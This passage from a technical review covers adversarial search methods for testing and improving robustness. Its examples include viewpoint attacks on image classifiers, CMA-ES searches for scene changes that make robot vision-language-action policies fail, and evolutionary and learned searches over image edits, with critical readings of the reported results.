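Sharing the mixtures within a class depends on similar objects having similar weaknesses. Ruan and colleagues plotted the loss for several sofas and found that the bad viewpoints were nearly the same. Sharing also counters overfitting late in training, when the mixtures become less varied and produce only a few viewpoints. Too much sharing lowered accuracy again, as did too many Gaussians.

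*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, reports that GMVFool takes 3 minutes per object, while ViewFool took 8 hours on the same type of graphics processor. Both use 5,000 renders at their stated settings, so the speed-up must come almost entirely from Instant-NGP, a much faster version of NeRF, and not from the mixture.

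### How much the search added

The table gives accuracy on the attacked test objects, along with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ViT-B/16 is a transformer classifier.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, single-Gaussian attack | ResNet-50, mixture attack | ViT-B/16, mixture attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.60% | 8.28% | 8.98% | 29.10% |
| Common views added | 85.76% | 16.52% | 19.30% | 46.48% |
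| Random views added | 85.82% | 34.80% | 33.52% | 67.34% |
| VIAT, single Gaussian | 85.66% | 55.12% | 58.75% | 82.03% |
| VIAT, mixture | 85.70% | 59.84% | 59.61% | 83.13% |

Random views accounted for almost half of ResNet-50's improvement under the mixture attack and for about 70% of ViT-B/16's. Searching for bad views added 26 points for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B/16, and accuracy on photographs fell by only a fraction of a point, if at all.

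The evidence for the mixture itself is weaker. The mixture beat the single Gaussian by less than a point under the mixture attack and by 4.7 points under the single-Gaussian attack. Ruan and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixture reduces overfitting to one attack. But there were only 100 test objects, so even a gap of several points could be due to chance.

Ruan and colleagues did not compare VIAT with training on the worst of k random views. That comparison would show how much of the gain depends on using a distribution. Random augmentation uses one render per training example and no search, while VIAT uses millions of renders to search. For ordinary rotations, training on the worst of ten random draws improved considerably on random augmentation.

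The training and test attacks were also closely related. Both attacks in the table use NES, the same renderer and the same camera limits, so a failure that NES tends to miss would be absent from both training and evaluation. A grid over yaw and pitch, or a few thousand random views of each test object, would have been a more independent check.

Ruan and colleagues also certified models by applying randomized smoothing to the camera parameters. VIAT raised ResNet-50's average certified radius from 0.105 to 0.150. A radius of 0.1 allows changes of about 3°, 7° or 18°, depending on which angle changes. Each certificate covers a small region around one natural viewpoint, and only for images from the neural renderer. They can't confirm the accuracies in the table, which are for attacks over the whole range of yaw.

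### Smaller gains on real images

The gains were much smaller on real images. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on frames from Objectron, a collection of videos in which the camera circles everyday objects.

| Object | Standard training | VIAT |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe | 76.28% | 76.73% |
| Camera | 81.42% | 86.93% |
| Mug | 97.67% | 99.07% |
| Chair | 38.82% | 39.75% |
| Computer | 60.19% | 63.40% |

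The gain averages 2.3 points, compared with about 50 under the attacks. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, accuracy rose from 35.92% to 37.39%, while augmentation with random views reached 36.02%.

We can't conclude from these numbers that VIAT fails on real objects, because the attacks search for bad viewpoints, whereas the videos and photographs mostly contain views that people chose. A model could improve greatly at its worst viewpoints while its average accuracy over ordinary ones barely changed. The synthetic training objects may also differ too much from real ones in texture, lighting and background for the gains to carry over. To separate these explanations, one could film new objects from every side and compare each model's accuracy on its own worst frames.

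### Viewpoints in vision-language models

Ruan and colleagues also used their attack on a standard ViT-B/16 to find viewpoints for a fixed benchmark, ImageNet-V+, with about 100,000 images. They then tested other models on it. Among models that match images with text, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder scored 66.60% on renders of the same objects from many directions and 37.99% on ImageNet-V+. The largest version of BLIP-2 fell from 83.76% to 57.92%.

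A fixed benchmark makes models easy to compare, but it doesn't include a search for each model's own failures, so its scores are likely to overstate robustness more than a direct attack on each model would. In ViewFool's tests, viewpoints found by attacking ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 87% of the time but Swin-B, a transformer, only 60% of the time.

VIAT's own results on ImageNet-V+ need more caution because the benchmark uses the same 1,000 objects, 900 of which VIAT trained on. VIAT raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on the benchmark from 11.80% to 75.49%, but the accuracy on the 100 held-out objects is the safer figure, given the gap between known and new objects in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment.

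*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) adapts existing vision-language models to changes of viewpoint by training only a small fraction of their parameters. It improved three versions of OpenCLIP:

| Image encoder | ImageNet-V+ before | ImageNet-V+ after | Gain on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 37.1% | 59.5% | 1.3 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 44.2% | 61.7% | 2.1 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 53.2% | 69.8% | 2.1 points |

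For ViT-B/32, the tuning changed 6.6 million of 151 million parameters. The gains are large for so little training, but the benchmark images were fixed before the tuning, so they can't reveal failures specific to the tuned models.

Training against pixel attacks is unlikely to substitute for training against viewpoint changes. Adversarially trained ResNet-50 models did poorly on ViewFool's earlier benchmark. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP models on naturally difficult images rather than viewpoints, and found that those hardened against pixel attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP.

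Some viewpoints hide what an object is. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) calls a viewpoint unstable if a small camera movement greatly changes the features a model computes from the image. It divides unstable viewpoints into unusual ones, such as an object seen upside down, and accidental ones, such as a painting seen exactly edge-on. On renders of household products, the correct category was among CLIP's top five guesses for 68.74% of stable views, 42.56% of unusual ones and 3.00% of accidental ones. The division is approximate, since clusters in CLIP's features agreed with a person's labels for accidental views only 69% of the time.

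Accidental viewpoints are a problem for robust training because the image may no longer show enough to identify the object. A search for the single worst viewpoint could keep returning to them, and the model would then train on images that nobody could classify. A search for a broad distribution of viewpoints is less likely to settle on them, because the painting comes back into view when the camera moves a few degrees.

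## Robot policies in simulation: evolutionary search without gradients

A viewpoint attack renders one image per query, but testing a robot takes a whole simulated run, in which each movement changes what the camera sees next. Vision-language-action (VLA) models control robots by taking camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputting the next small movement. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searched for changes to a simulated scene that make these models fail at tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects.

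### The parameters and the missing gradient

Liu and colleagues ran a separate search for each type of change:

| Change | Parameters | What they set |
|---|---|---|
| Object rotation | 3 | Yaw, pitch and roll of an important object |
| Light | 4 | Two coordinates, the radius and the brightness of a spot of light |
| Printed image | 2 | Position on the table of a barcode, QR code or everyday picture |

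The model outputs seven numbers at each step: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for the gripper. The simulator then works out the contacts and forces and renders the next image. Its code is not differentiable, so it provides no gradient of the final outcome with respect to the object's starting angle. The outcome is also either success or failure, so a tiny change in the angle usually doesn't change it.

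### CMA-ES step by step

The search uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs only a ranking of the settings it tries. It keeps a normal distribution over the parameters, with mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C. The matrix describes the distribution's shape, including which parameters tend to change together. The natural evolution strategies in ViewFool adjusted each parameter's spread separately. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes a loop that works like this when the goal is to cause failures:

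1. **Sample.** Draw a group of settings from the distribution: $x_k \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C)$.
2. **Rank.** Run the robot in each setting and sort the settings by damage.
3. **Move the mean.** Take a weighted average of the most damaging settings, usually the top half, with more weight on the worst.
4. **Reshape the covariance.** Stretch the distribution along the steps that led to those settings.
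5. **Adapt the step size.** Lengthen the steps if recent moves of the mean point the same way, and shorten them if the moves cancel out.

Suppose yaw and pitch both start at 0°, the step size is 20° and C is the identity matrix. Of six settings, the three most damaging are, in order, (30°, 20°), (20°, 10°) and (10°, 20°). With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the mean moves to (23.3°, 16.7°).

The basic covariance update is

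$$C \leftarrow (1-c)\,C + c\sum_i w_i\, y_i y_i^{\mathsf T}, \qquad y_i = \frac{x_i - m_{\text{old}}}{\sigma}$$

where the weights are w and the learning rate is c. With c = 0.2, yaw and pitch now have a correlation of about 0.2, because all three successful steps increased both angles. The full algorithm adds a term for the direction in which the mean has recently travelled. The steps start from the old mean for a reason. Hansen shows that measuring them from the new mean would shrink the distribution in the direction of progress, and the search could stop too early.

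For the step size, the algorithm keeps a running sum p of the mean's recent moves, rescaled so that all directions count equally:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\!\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\lVert p\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathcal{N}(0,I)\rVert} - 1\right)\right)$$

The constants c_σ and d_σ control how quickly the step size changes. The steps grow if p is longer than random moves would make it. This helps keep the search from stopping too early on a slope, but it can still settle on a low peak, which larger groups make less likely. Liu and colleagues used groups of 10, slightly more than the usual default of 6 to 8 for two to four parameters.

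### Scoring a run

Each search maximizes this score:

$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(a_i^{\text{normal}},\, a_i^{\text{changed}}\big) + \lambda F$$

The first term compares the robot's action at each of N time steps with its action in the unchanged scene. The cosine is 1 when two actions point in the same direction and −1 when they are opposite. F is 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds, and λ is a large bonus.

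Deviation alone is a misleading score because a robot can complete the same task in many ways. Suppose a run lasts 200 steps. In one setting, the robot reaches around the other side of a bowl and succeeds, with an average cosine of 0.2. In another, it moves almost normally but drops the bowl at the end, with an average cosine of 0.95. The deviation scores are −40 and −190, so the successful run is ranked as the worse case. Adding a bonus of 500 for failure raises the failed run's score to 310, which ranks it first.

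For runs of at most N steps, any bonus above 2N ranks every failure above every success. Raising the bonus further changes nothing, because CMA-ES uses only the ranking. The deviation term is still useful early in a search, when every run may succeed and the bonus can't be used to rank them.

### Failure rates before and after the search

The table gives average failure rates over LIBERO's four groups of tasks. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster, retuned version of OpenVLA. UniVLA learned partly from internet videos, and π0.5 comes from the company Physical Intelligence.

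| Model | Unchanged | Rotation, random | Rotation, searched | Light, random | Light, searched | Image, random | Image, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56.0% | 83.0% | 38.0% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 71.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% | 26.0% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 56.0% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% | 88.0% | 12.5% | 34.5% | 14.3% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35.0% | 86.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 46.0% |

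A low failure rate in the unchanged scene did not predict a low worst-case failure rate. π0.5 failed least often in the unchanged scene, but it failed slightly more often than OpenVLA under rotations found by the search.

CMA-ES could try up to 500 settings, 10 in each of 50 rounds, while the random arm drew settings without choosing among them, so the random and searched columns don't compare searches with equal budgets. OpenVLA's 56.0% is therefore its failure rate at typical rotations, and 83.0% is its rate at rotations selected to cause failures. ViewFool's random baseline had the same weakness.

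A fair comparison would draw 500 random settings, keep the most damaging one and test it again with new runs. Random search might do well in that comparison. On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, π0.5 failed under 18% of random rotations. If those failures were spread evenly over the tasks, ten random draws would include at least one failure 86% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that optimization is strictly necessary to expose the models' limits, but their random baseline can't establish that.

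CMA-ES found regions where failure is much more common than usual. On the same tasks, π0.5 failed 98% of the time under rotations drawn from the final distribution, compared with 18% under random rotations. When Liu and colleagues made the final distribution ten times as wide, the failure rate fell to 18% as well.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares CMA-ES with random draws near the normal scene, giving each method 3,200 runs. It varies 25 parameters, including object positions, the camera, the light and the table's colour, and counts the settings in which a model failed in some but not all of four runs. Random draws found few such settings for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and CMA-ES found more. This supports using search when there are many parameters, although the count measures how many failures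 a method finds, not how bad the worst one is.

Evolutionary search can also need more runs than a tester can carry out. *DMT-Attack* (2026) searched for object textures that make robots fail. When limited to 30 runs, two evolutionary searches succeeded 31.7% and 33.8% of the time, compared with 19.7% for random textures. A method that learned from earlier attacks on other tasks succeeded 51.2% of the time with a limit of 3 runs, not counting the 200 runs in those earlier attacks.

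### Impossible tasks and training on failures

Some of the failures under rotation may be due to the task rather than the model. Liu and colleagues let objects take any orientation, to cover cases such as a knocked-over cup, but they don't describe checking that the task was still possible. For example, a robot can't put anything into an upside-down bowl without first turning it over, and it may never have been trained to do that.

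Zhao and colleagues moved objects back when a change contradicted the instruction, and gave a setting no credit if all four runs failed. At least one success shows that the task is possible, but the rule also discards real failures. If a policy fails 90% of the time in a solvable setting, it will fail all four runs about 66% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then trained π0.5 on the failures they had found. Its worst-case failure rate fell from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotations, from 45.5% to 24.3% for printed images and from 12.3% to 6.3% for light. Its failure rate in the unchanged scene rose only from 4.0% to 5.0%. Separating the effect of the search from that of training on more varied scenes would require a comparison with a model trained on random changes.

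Zhao and colleagues did make that comparison. They trained each model on its own successful runs in the difficult settings. Their method, Q-DEG, uses CMA-ES but also rewards settings that produce new patterns of activity inside the model. The table gives average success rates over the normal tasks and three sets of difficult settings kept out of training.

| Source of training settings | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
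|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.17% | 61.35% | 67.20% |
| Random draws | 49.44% | 70.10% | 68.70% |
| CMA-ES | 45.52% | 64.83% | 79.14% |
| Q-DEG | 56.07% | 79.21% | 80.88% |

Plain CMA-ES produced better training data than random draws for π0.5 but worse data for the other two models. The settings it found clustered around a few failures, so the models probably learned to handle little beyond those. VIAT used a mixture of Gaussians to try to prevent the same problem with camera viewpoints. The evidence that variety helps is stronger for robot policies, since Q-DEG had the highest average for all three models.

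### Lighting changes in RoboLab

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, seem to contradict the lighting results from Eva-VLA. They changed the colour of the light, added moving shadows and varied the brightness by a factor of 500, all without searching for a worst case. They report that models succeeded in 90–100% of runs, but their detailed results show this only for π0.5:

| Lighting | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
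|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposed | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The apparent conflict between Eva-VLA and RoboLab over lighting comes mostly from which models they tested. In Eva-VLA, π0.5 succeeded in 95% of runs under random lighting and 88% after the search, close to its results in RoboLab. The severe lighting failures in Eva-VLA came from OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which RoboLab did not test.

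The search also matters, but how much depends on the model. Compared with random lighting, the search raised the failure rate by 7 points for π0.5, 22 for UniVLA and 25 for OpenVLA. Random tests are a poor guide to the worst case for a model like UniVLA, whose failure rate rose only from 7.3% to 12.5% under random lighting but reached 34.5% after the search.

The lighting ranges, tasks and training data also differ. RoboLab varied brightness over a very wide range. Eva-VLA excluded extreme over- and underexposure but could place a spot of light anywhere in the workspace, and a bright spot beside the target may confuse a model more than a dim room does. RoboLab tested lighting on only two simple tasks, putting a banana, or a banana and a cube, into a bowl. Eva-VLA's models had trained on LIBERO's simulated scenes, so they may have been less used to changes in light than RoboLab's, which had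 trained on recordings of real robots.

Other recent models also handle lighting changes well in tests that don't search for the worst lighting. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) provides a fixed set of altered LIBERO scenes, and *DIVA* (2026) counts 1,142 lighting variants among them. A model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded on 94.92% of the lighting variants, but on only 65.67% of the variants that changed the camera and 60.77% of those that changed the robot's starting position. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 98.3% under lighting changes.

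### When one run is not enough

An image classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, so one error proves that a perturbation can fool it. A robot can succeed in one run and fail in the next under the same setting, because both the model and the simulator can be random. A search can therefore overstate the worst case as well as understate it. A model that fails 4% of the time in every setting would fail in about 20 of 500 settings tried once each, and the search would wrongly count those 20 as worse than the rest. Testing the chosen settings again with new runs corrects this.

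Noise also disturbs the ranking that guides CMA-ES. Suppose two settings have true failure rates of 30% and 60%. With one run each, they are ranked correctly 42% of the time, tied 46% and reversed 12%. With four runs each, they are ranked correctly 71% of the time. A large failure bonus makes an unlucky run especially misleading because it sends that setting to the top of the ranking. Hansen notes that the step-size rule also works poorly when scores are very noisy.

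Estimating a rate accurately takes many runs. Yang and colleagues calculate that ten runs leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%, and 19 points when it is near 90%. They recommend at least 100 runs per task for detailed comparisons. Running each of the 500 settings in a search 100 times would take 50,000 runs.

Martin and Collins (2026), in *Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems*, reduce this cost with a method called AS-CMA. It spends more measurement time on settings that will be hard to rank. It decides this before measuring anything, on the assumption that settings close together will have similar scores. The largest measurement error it allows for a setting, as a fraction of the score, is

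$$\varepsilon = \frac{k\,d}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta\,\bar{y}}$$

where d is the distance to the nearest other setting in the group, k is the typical change in score per unit of distance, and ȳ is the average score. The constant β sets how reliable the ranking should be. At the recommended value of 1.3, two neighbours end up in the right order about 90% of the time if the estimates are correct. Halving the distance halves the allowed error, which takes four times as many runs if the error shrinks with the square root of their number.

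On four test functions with added noise, AS-CMA came within 5% of the best value and stayed there in 393 of 400 attempts. It was 24% to 65% faster than CMA-ES with the best fixed measurement time for each function, though on one function the difference could have been due to chance. Bayesian optimization was even faster on the two simpler functions but unreliable on the other two. Martin and Collins also used AS-CMA to tune a walking exoskeleton for one person.

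AS-CMA may suit robot failures less well. Its distance rule relies on scores changing gradually, but a failure bonus makes them jump, so neighbouring settings can be easy to rank. AS-CMA also requires knowing in advance how noise falls with measurement time, but the noise in a pass-or-fail test depends on the failure rate itself. And it never returns to a setting it has measured, partly because a person needs minutes to adjust each time an exoskeleton changes. A simulator can restart any setting immediately, so a tester could run every setting a few times and then add runs only where they might change the ranking. Martin and Collins tested a method of this type, and it beat AS-CMA on one of the four functions but was much slower on the others.

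## Discrete image edits: evolutionary search and learned attackers

CMA-ES searches over numbers such as angles and positions, where a small step has a clear meaning, but there is no small step between sharpening an image and reddening it. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) searched for the most damaging chains of such edits.

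### Counting the chains

Volpi and Murino used ten edits. Six have 20 strengths each: autocontrast, sharpness, brightness, colour, contrast and solarize, which inverts the brightest pixels. Three add a value to the red, green or blue channel and have 30 strengths each. The last, conversion to grayscale, has one. This gives 6 × 20 + 3 × 30 + 1 = 211 options. A chain can repeat an edit, so there are 211³ = 9,393,931 chains of three edits and about 418 billion chains of five.

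Hsiung and colleagues replaced the order of their edits with weights so that they could use gradients. Volpi and Murino kept the choices discrete and used only the model's outputs. They looked for the one chain T that most reduces accuracy over a whole set of images:

$$\min_{T}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

A separate chain for each image, as the inner maximization requires, can do much more damage. Suppose three images have these losses under three edits:

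| | Brighten | Redden | Sharpen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Image 2 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Image 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The best shared edit gives an average loss of 1.0, but choosing an edit for each image gives 2.2. If the classifier is wrong whenever the loss is above 0.69, it misclassifies one image with the shared edit and all three with separate edits.

Volpi and Murino chose a shared chain because they wanted to find conditions that harm a model in general, such as the light at dusk. But even if the search finds the worst shared chain, accuracy under that chain is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

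### Random and genetic search

Their random search is worst-of-k, with each chain tested on the whole set of images. Their genetic search works like this:

1. Draw ten random chains and measure the model's accuracy under each.
2. Pick parents with probability proportional to one divided by that accuracy. A chain that leaves accuracy at 20% is four times as likely to become a parent as one that leaves it at 80%.
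3. Cut two parents at the same random point and swap their ends.
4. Replace each edit with a random one 10% of the time.
5. Measure the ten new chains, remember the most damaging one so far and return to step 2.

Swapping the ends of two chains helps when an edit does similar damage in different chains. Suppose one chain is harmful because it starts by brightening the image, and another because it ends with grayscale and solarize. Cutting both after the first edit and swapping their ends produces a chain with all three harmful edits.

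The table gives accuracy under the most damaging chain each search found. For the genetic search, that chain is chosen from all the repeated runs. CamVid is a dataset of street scenes in which the model labels every pixel.

| Task | Edits per chain | Unchanged images | Random search | Chains tried | Genetic search | Chains tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 99.3% | 16.0% | 10,000 | 12.2% | 6,000 |
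| CIFAR10 | 5 | 94.6% | 72.4% | 1,000 | 56.5% | 3,030 |
| CamVid | 5 | 86.2% | 45.8% | 500 | 31.1% | 1,530 |
| Face detection | 3 | 87.8% | 78.9% | 15,000 | 70.5% | 6,060 |
| Face detection | 5 | 87.8% | 51.6% | 15,000 | 17.4% | 6,060 |

On CIFAR10 and CamVid, the genetic search tried three times as many chains as random search, which could explain some of its lead. The face detector gives better evidence, because the genetic search did far more damage there with fewer than half as many chains. On MNIST, after about 310 chains, it typically found one more damaging than 99.9% of random chains. A random search of that length would find one only 27% of the time. But the genetic search was less consistent. Its CIFAR10 result had a standard deviation of 15 points across three trained models, compared with under three points for random search.

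Both searches also produced data for a stronger attack that Volpi and Murino did not report. The random search on MNIST tested each of its 10,000 chains on all 1,000 images. Recording which images each chain fooled would have let them attack each image with the worst of the 10,000 chains for that image, with no extra queries. Accuracy under this attack would have been at most 16.0%, and probably much lower.

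### Training on the worst chains found

Volpi and Murino used the same searches in training. They keep a pool of chains, which at first contains only the unchanged image. The model trains for a while on images edited with chains drawn at random from the pool. A search then finds the chain that most harms the current model and adds it to the pool, and training resumes. On MNIST they did this 100 times. Each random search tried 100 chains on 1,000 training images, so the searches took 10 million forward passes in total.

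The table gives each model's accuracy on unchanged images and under a new genetic search run against that model after training. "Random chains" means ordinary augmentation with chains drawn from the whole set.

| Training | MNIST, unchanged | MNIST, searched | CIFAR10, unchanged | CIFAR10, searched | CamVid, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.3% | 12.2% | 94.6% | 56.5% | 31.1% |
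| Random chains | 99.3% | 92.7% | 94.4% | 86.2% | 81.1% |
| Pool from random search | 99.2% | 97.9% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 82.4% |
| Pool from genetic search | 99.3% | 97.7% | 94.6% | 91.3% | 82.2% |

Random chains produced most of the improvement. Searching added about five points on MNIST, up to five on CIFAR10 and about one on CamVid. The pool also helped the MNIST models classify images from a different source, photographed house numbers. Their accuracy there was 36.5% after standard training, 39.5% with random chains and 48.9% with the genetic pool.

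### A policy network that proposes edits

Volpi and Murino start a new search in every round, whereas amortized search carries information from one round to the next, as VIAT did with its stored viewpoint distributions.

*Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy network to propose edits that raise a classifier's loss. The goal was better accuracy on ordinary images, not worst-case robustness. The method builds on AutoAugment, which trains thousands of small models to learn which edits improve accuracy. Each policy the network proposes contains five pairs of edits. Each edit has one of 16 types and one of ten strengths, which gives 160¹⁰, or about 10²², possible policies. For each image, the training code picks one of the five pairs at random.

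Many of the edits have no usable gradient, so Zhang and colleagues used REINFORCE, an estimator from reinforcement learning. Let p(τ) be the probability that a policy network with weights ψ proposes policy τ, and let L(τ) be the classifier's average loss under τ. The expected loss is the sum of p(τ)L(τ) over all policies. Only p depends on ψ, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

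$$\nabla_\psi\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\big[L(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\big[L(\tau)\,\nabla_\psi \log p(\tau)\big] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \tilde L_m\, \nabla_\psi \log p(\tau_m)$$

where M is the number of sampled policies and L̃ is the loss after normalization across them. The formula never differentiates the edits or the classifier. It makes policies with high losses more likely and those with low losses less likely. Natural evolution strategies use the same identity for a normal distribution.

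Suppose the network chooses between rotating and brightening an image, and a score s sets the probability of rotating at 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At s = 0, each edit has probability 0.5, and the derivative of the chosen edit's log-probability with respect to s is 0.5 for rotating and −0.5 for brightening. Two draws of rotation give losses of 2.0 and 1.6, and two of brightening give 0.8 and 0.4. Subtracting the average loss of 1.2 leaves 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.8. Multiplying each of these by its derivative and averaging gives a gradient estimate of 0.3. A step size of 1 raises s to 0.3 and the probability of rotating to 57%.

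Subtracting the average reduces the effect of chance. If both edits always had a loss of 1 and the network drew rotation three times out of four, the raw losses would give an estimate of 0.25 in favour of rotating. Subtracting the average loss makes the estimate zero.

At the start of each epoch, or pass through the data, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight policies. They trained the classifier on eight edited copies of every batch, then used the average loss under each policy to update the policy network once at the end of the epoch.

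### Accuracy and search cost

The table gives error rates on unmodified test images.

| Dataset and classifier | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | Adversarial AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Wide-ResNet | 3.87% | 2.68% | 1.90% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 18.80% | 17.09% | 15.49% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.69% | 22.37% | 20.60% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-200 | 21.52% | 20.00% | 18.68% |

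For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, AutoAugment needed about 15,000 GPU hours to search and 160 to train. Adversarial AutoAugment needed 1,280 GPU hours in total, about a twelfth as much. Its search added almost no computation because it reused losses already computed in training, but training on eight copies of each image took eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

The eight copies also make the accuracy comparison uneven. On ImageNet, using eight copies with standard augmentation and a different learning-rate schedule lowered ResNet-50's error from 23.69% to 22.70%. Random policies lowered it to 21.68%, which is better than AutoAugment, and the learned policies lowered it to 20.60%. The policy network therefore accounts for about a third of the total gain.

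### Did the policy network find the worst edits?

Zhang and colleagues report that stronger edits became more common during training. In *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021) examined the published frequencies and found that the policy network still sampled the types of edit almost uniformly. They suspect it worked largely as a random sampler. This is plausible because the network learned from only 960 sampled policies over 120 epochs on ImageNet.

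Blaas and colleagues then replaced the network with an exhaustive search. At the end of each epoch, they measured the loss of every policy in a smaller search space on the whole training set and used the one with the highest loss. Compared with a baseline that only blanks out random patches, this lowered test accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100, while random edits raised it by 0.5 and 1.3 points.

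The exhaustive search also collapsed onto a few edits. Rotation, inversion and brightness made up more than half of its choices, and 77% of its edits had the highest strengths, compared with under 30% for the policy network. The objective favors this collapse, as ViewFool's would without its entropy term. Zhang and colleagues added a small penalty on low entropy to stop their network from settling too quickly.

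Training on bad cases doesn't always harm ordinary accuracy. Volpi and Murino also trained on the worst chains they found, and accuracy on unedited images barely changed. Their pool kept the unedited image and all the earlier chains, while the exhaustive search used one policy at a time, so the lack of variety may have done more harm than the difficulty of the edits. Blaas and colleagues also tried schedules that mixed easy and hard edits. All beat the baseline, but only one beat random edits on CIFAR-10, and only slightly, while none did on CIFAR-100.

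### One proposal for many images

Adversarial AutoAugment's policy network doesn't take the image as input, so, like a shared chain, it can't choose the worst edit for each image. It also samples edits from a distribution, which lowers the expected loss further below the per-image worst case. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Blaas and colleagues searched the same edits separately for each image, so the size of this gap is unknown.

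A network that takes the image as input could close part of the gap. *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (2026) trains one for an object detector. For each image, the network outputs probabilities over edits, and reinforcement learning rewards it for raising the detector's loss while preserving the image's structure. The detector is fixed while this policy network trains, and then the policy network is fixed while the detector trains. The network still has to predict a harmful edit from the image alone, whereas a direct search can try several edits and keep the one with the highest loss.

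Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, search separately for each image. Their method, AdA, passes the image through a network that normally reproduces or sharpens pictures, and changes that network's weights so that its output fools the classifier:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(c_{w+\delta}(x)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \nu\,\lVert w_i \rVert \;\text{ for every layer } i$$

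Here c is the image network, w is its original weights and δ is the change. With ν = 0.015, each layer's weights can change by at most 1.5% of their size. These changes can shift colours or alter fine detail in the output without anyone writing those edits by hand. AdA takes ten gradient steps per image on CIFAR10 and three on ImageNet. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through both networks. The search adjusts between about 59,000 and 2.2 million weights, depending on the image network.

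Calian and colleagues tested it on images with 15 common kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog. They mainly compared it with AugMix and DeepAugment, which apply random distortions without a search. The CIFAR10 figures are average error rates. The ImageNet figures are error rates weighted by those of an older network, so they aren't percentages of images.

| Training | CIFAR10, without AdA | CIFAR10, with AdA | ImageNet, without AdA | ImageNet, with AdA |
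|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other distortions | 29.37 | 15.47 | 82.40 | 75.03 |
| AugMix | 12.26 | 9.40 | 77.12 | 72.27 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 7.99 | 7.83 | 70.05 | 62.90 |

On CIFAR10, AdA alone did worse than AugMix alone and added almost nothing when combined with both random methods. On ImageNet, it improved on those two methods by seven points. The tests use fixed types of image corruption, so they measure average robustness to unfamiliar changes, not accuracy under AdA's own worst case.

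### Keeping up with the classifier

A learned attacker can lag behind the changing classifier, as VIAT's stored viewpoints can. Adversarial AutoAugment updates its attacker using losses collected over a whole epoch, during which the classifier has already improved.

The attacker in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott et al., 2020) is a small network that turns random numbers into noise, which is added to the image. The network handles each pixel separately and doesn't take the image as input, so it learns only which distribution of noise values does the most harm. Adding noise is differentiable, so gradient ascent can train the network without REINFORCE.

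The learned noise was a much stronger attack than Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise needed an L2 norm of 39.0 to fool a standard ResNet-50 on half of the ImageNet test images, while the learned noise needed only 16.2.

Rusak and colleagues then trained the generator and the classifier in turn. They regularly replaced the generator with one trained from scratch against the current classifier, which they describe as crucial for escaping local optima. They also saved old generators so that the classifier would stay robust to their noise. Half of each batch was unmodified, 30% had noise from the current generator and 20% had noise from earlier ones. This replay works like Volpi and Murino's pool of old chains.

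| Training | 15 kinds of damage | Without the noise types | Size of learned noise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 42.3% | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 47.1% | 31.8 |
| Learned noise | 51.1% | 47.7% | 95.4 |
| Learned noise, no replay | 48.9% | 46.5% | – |

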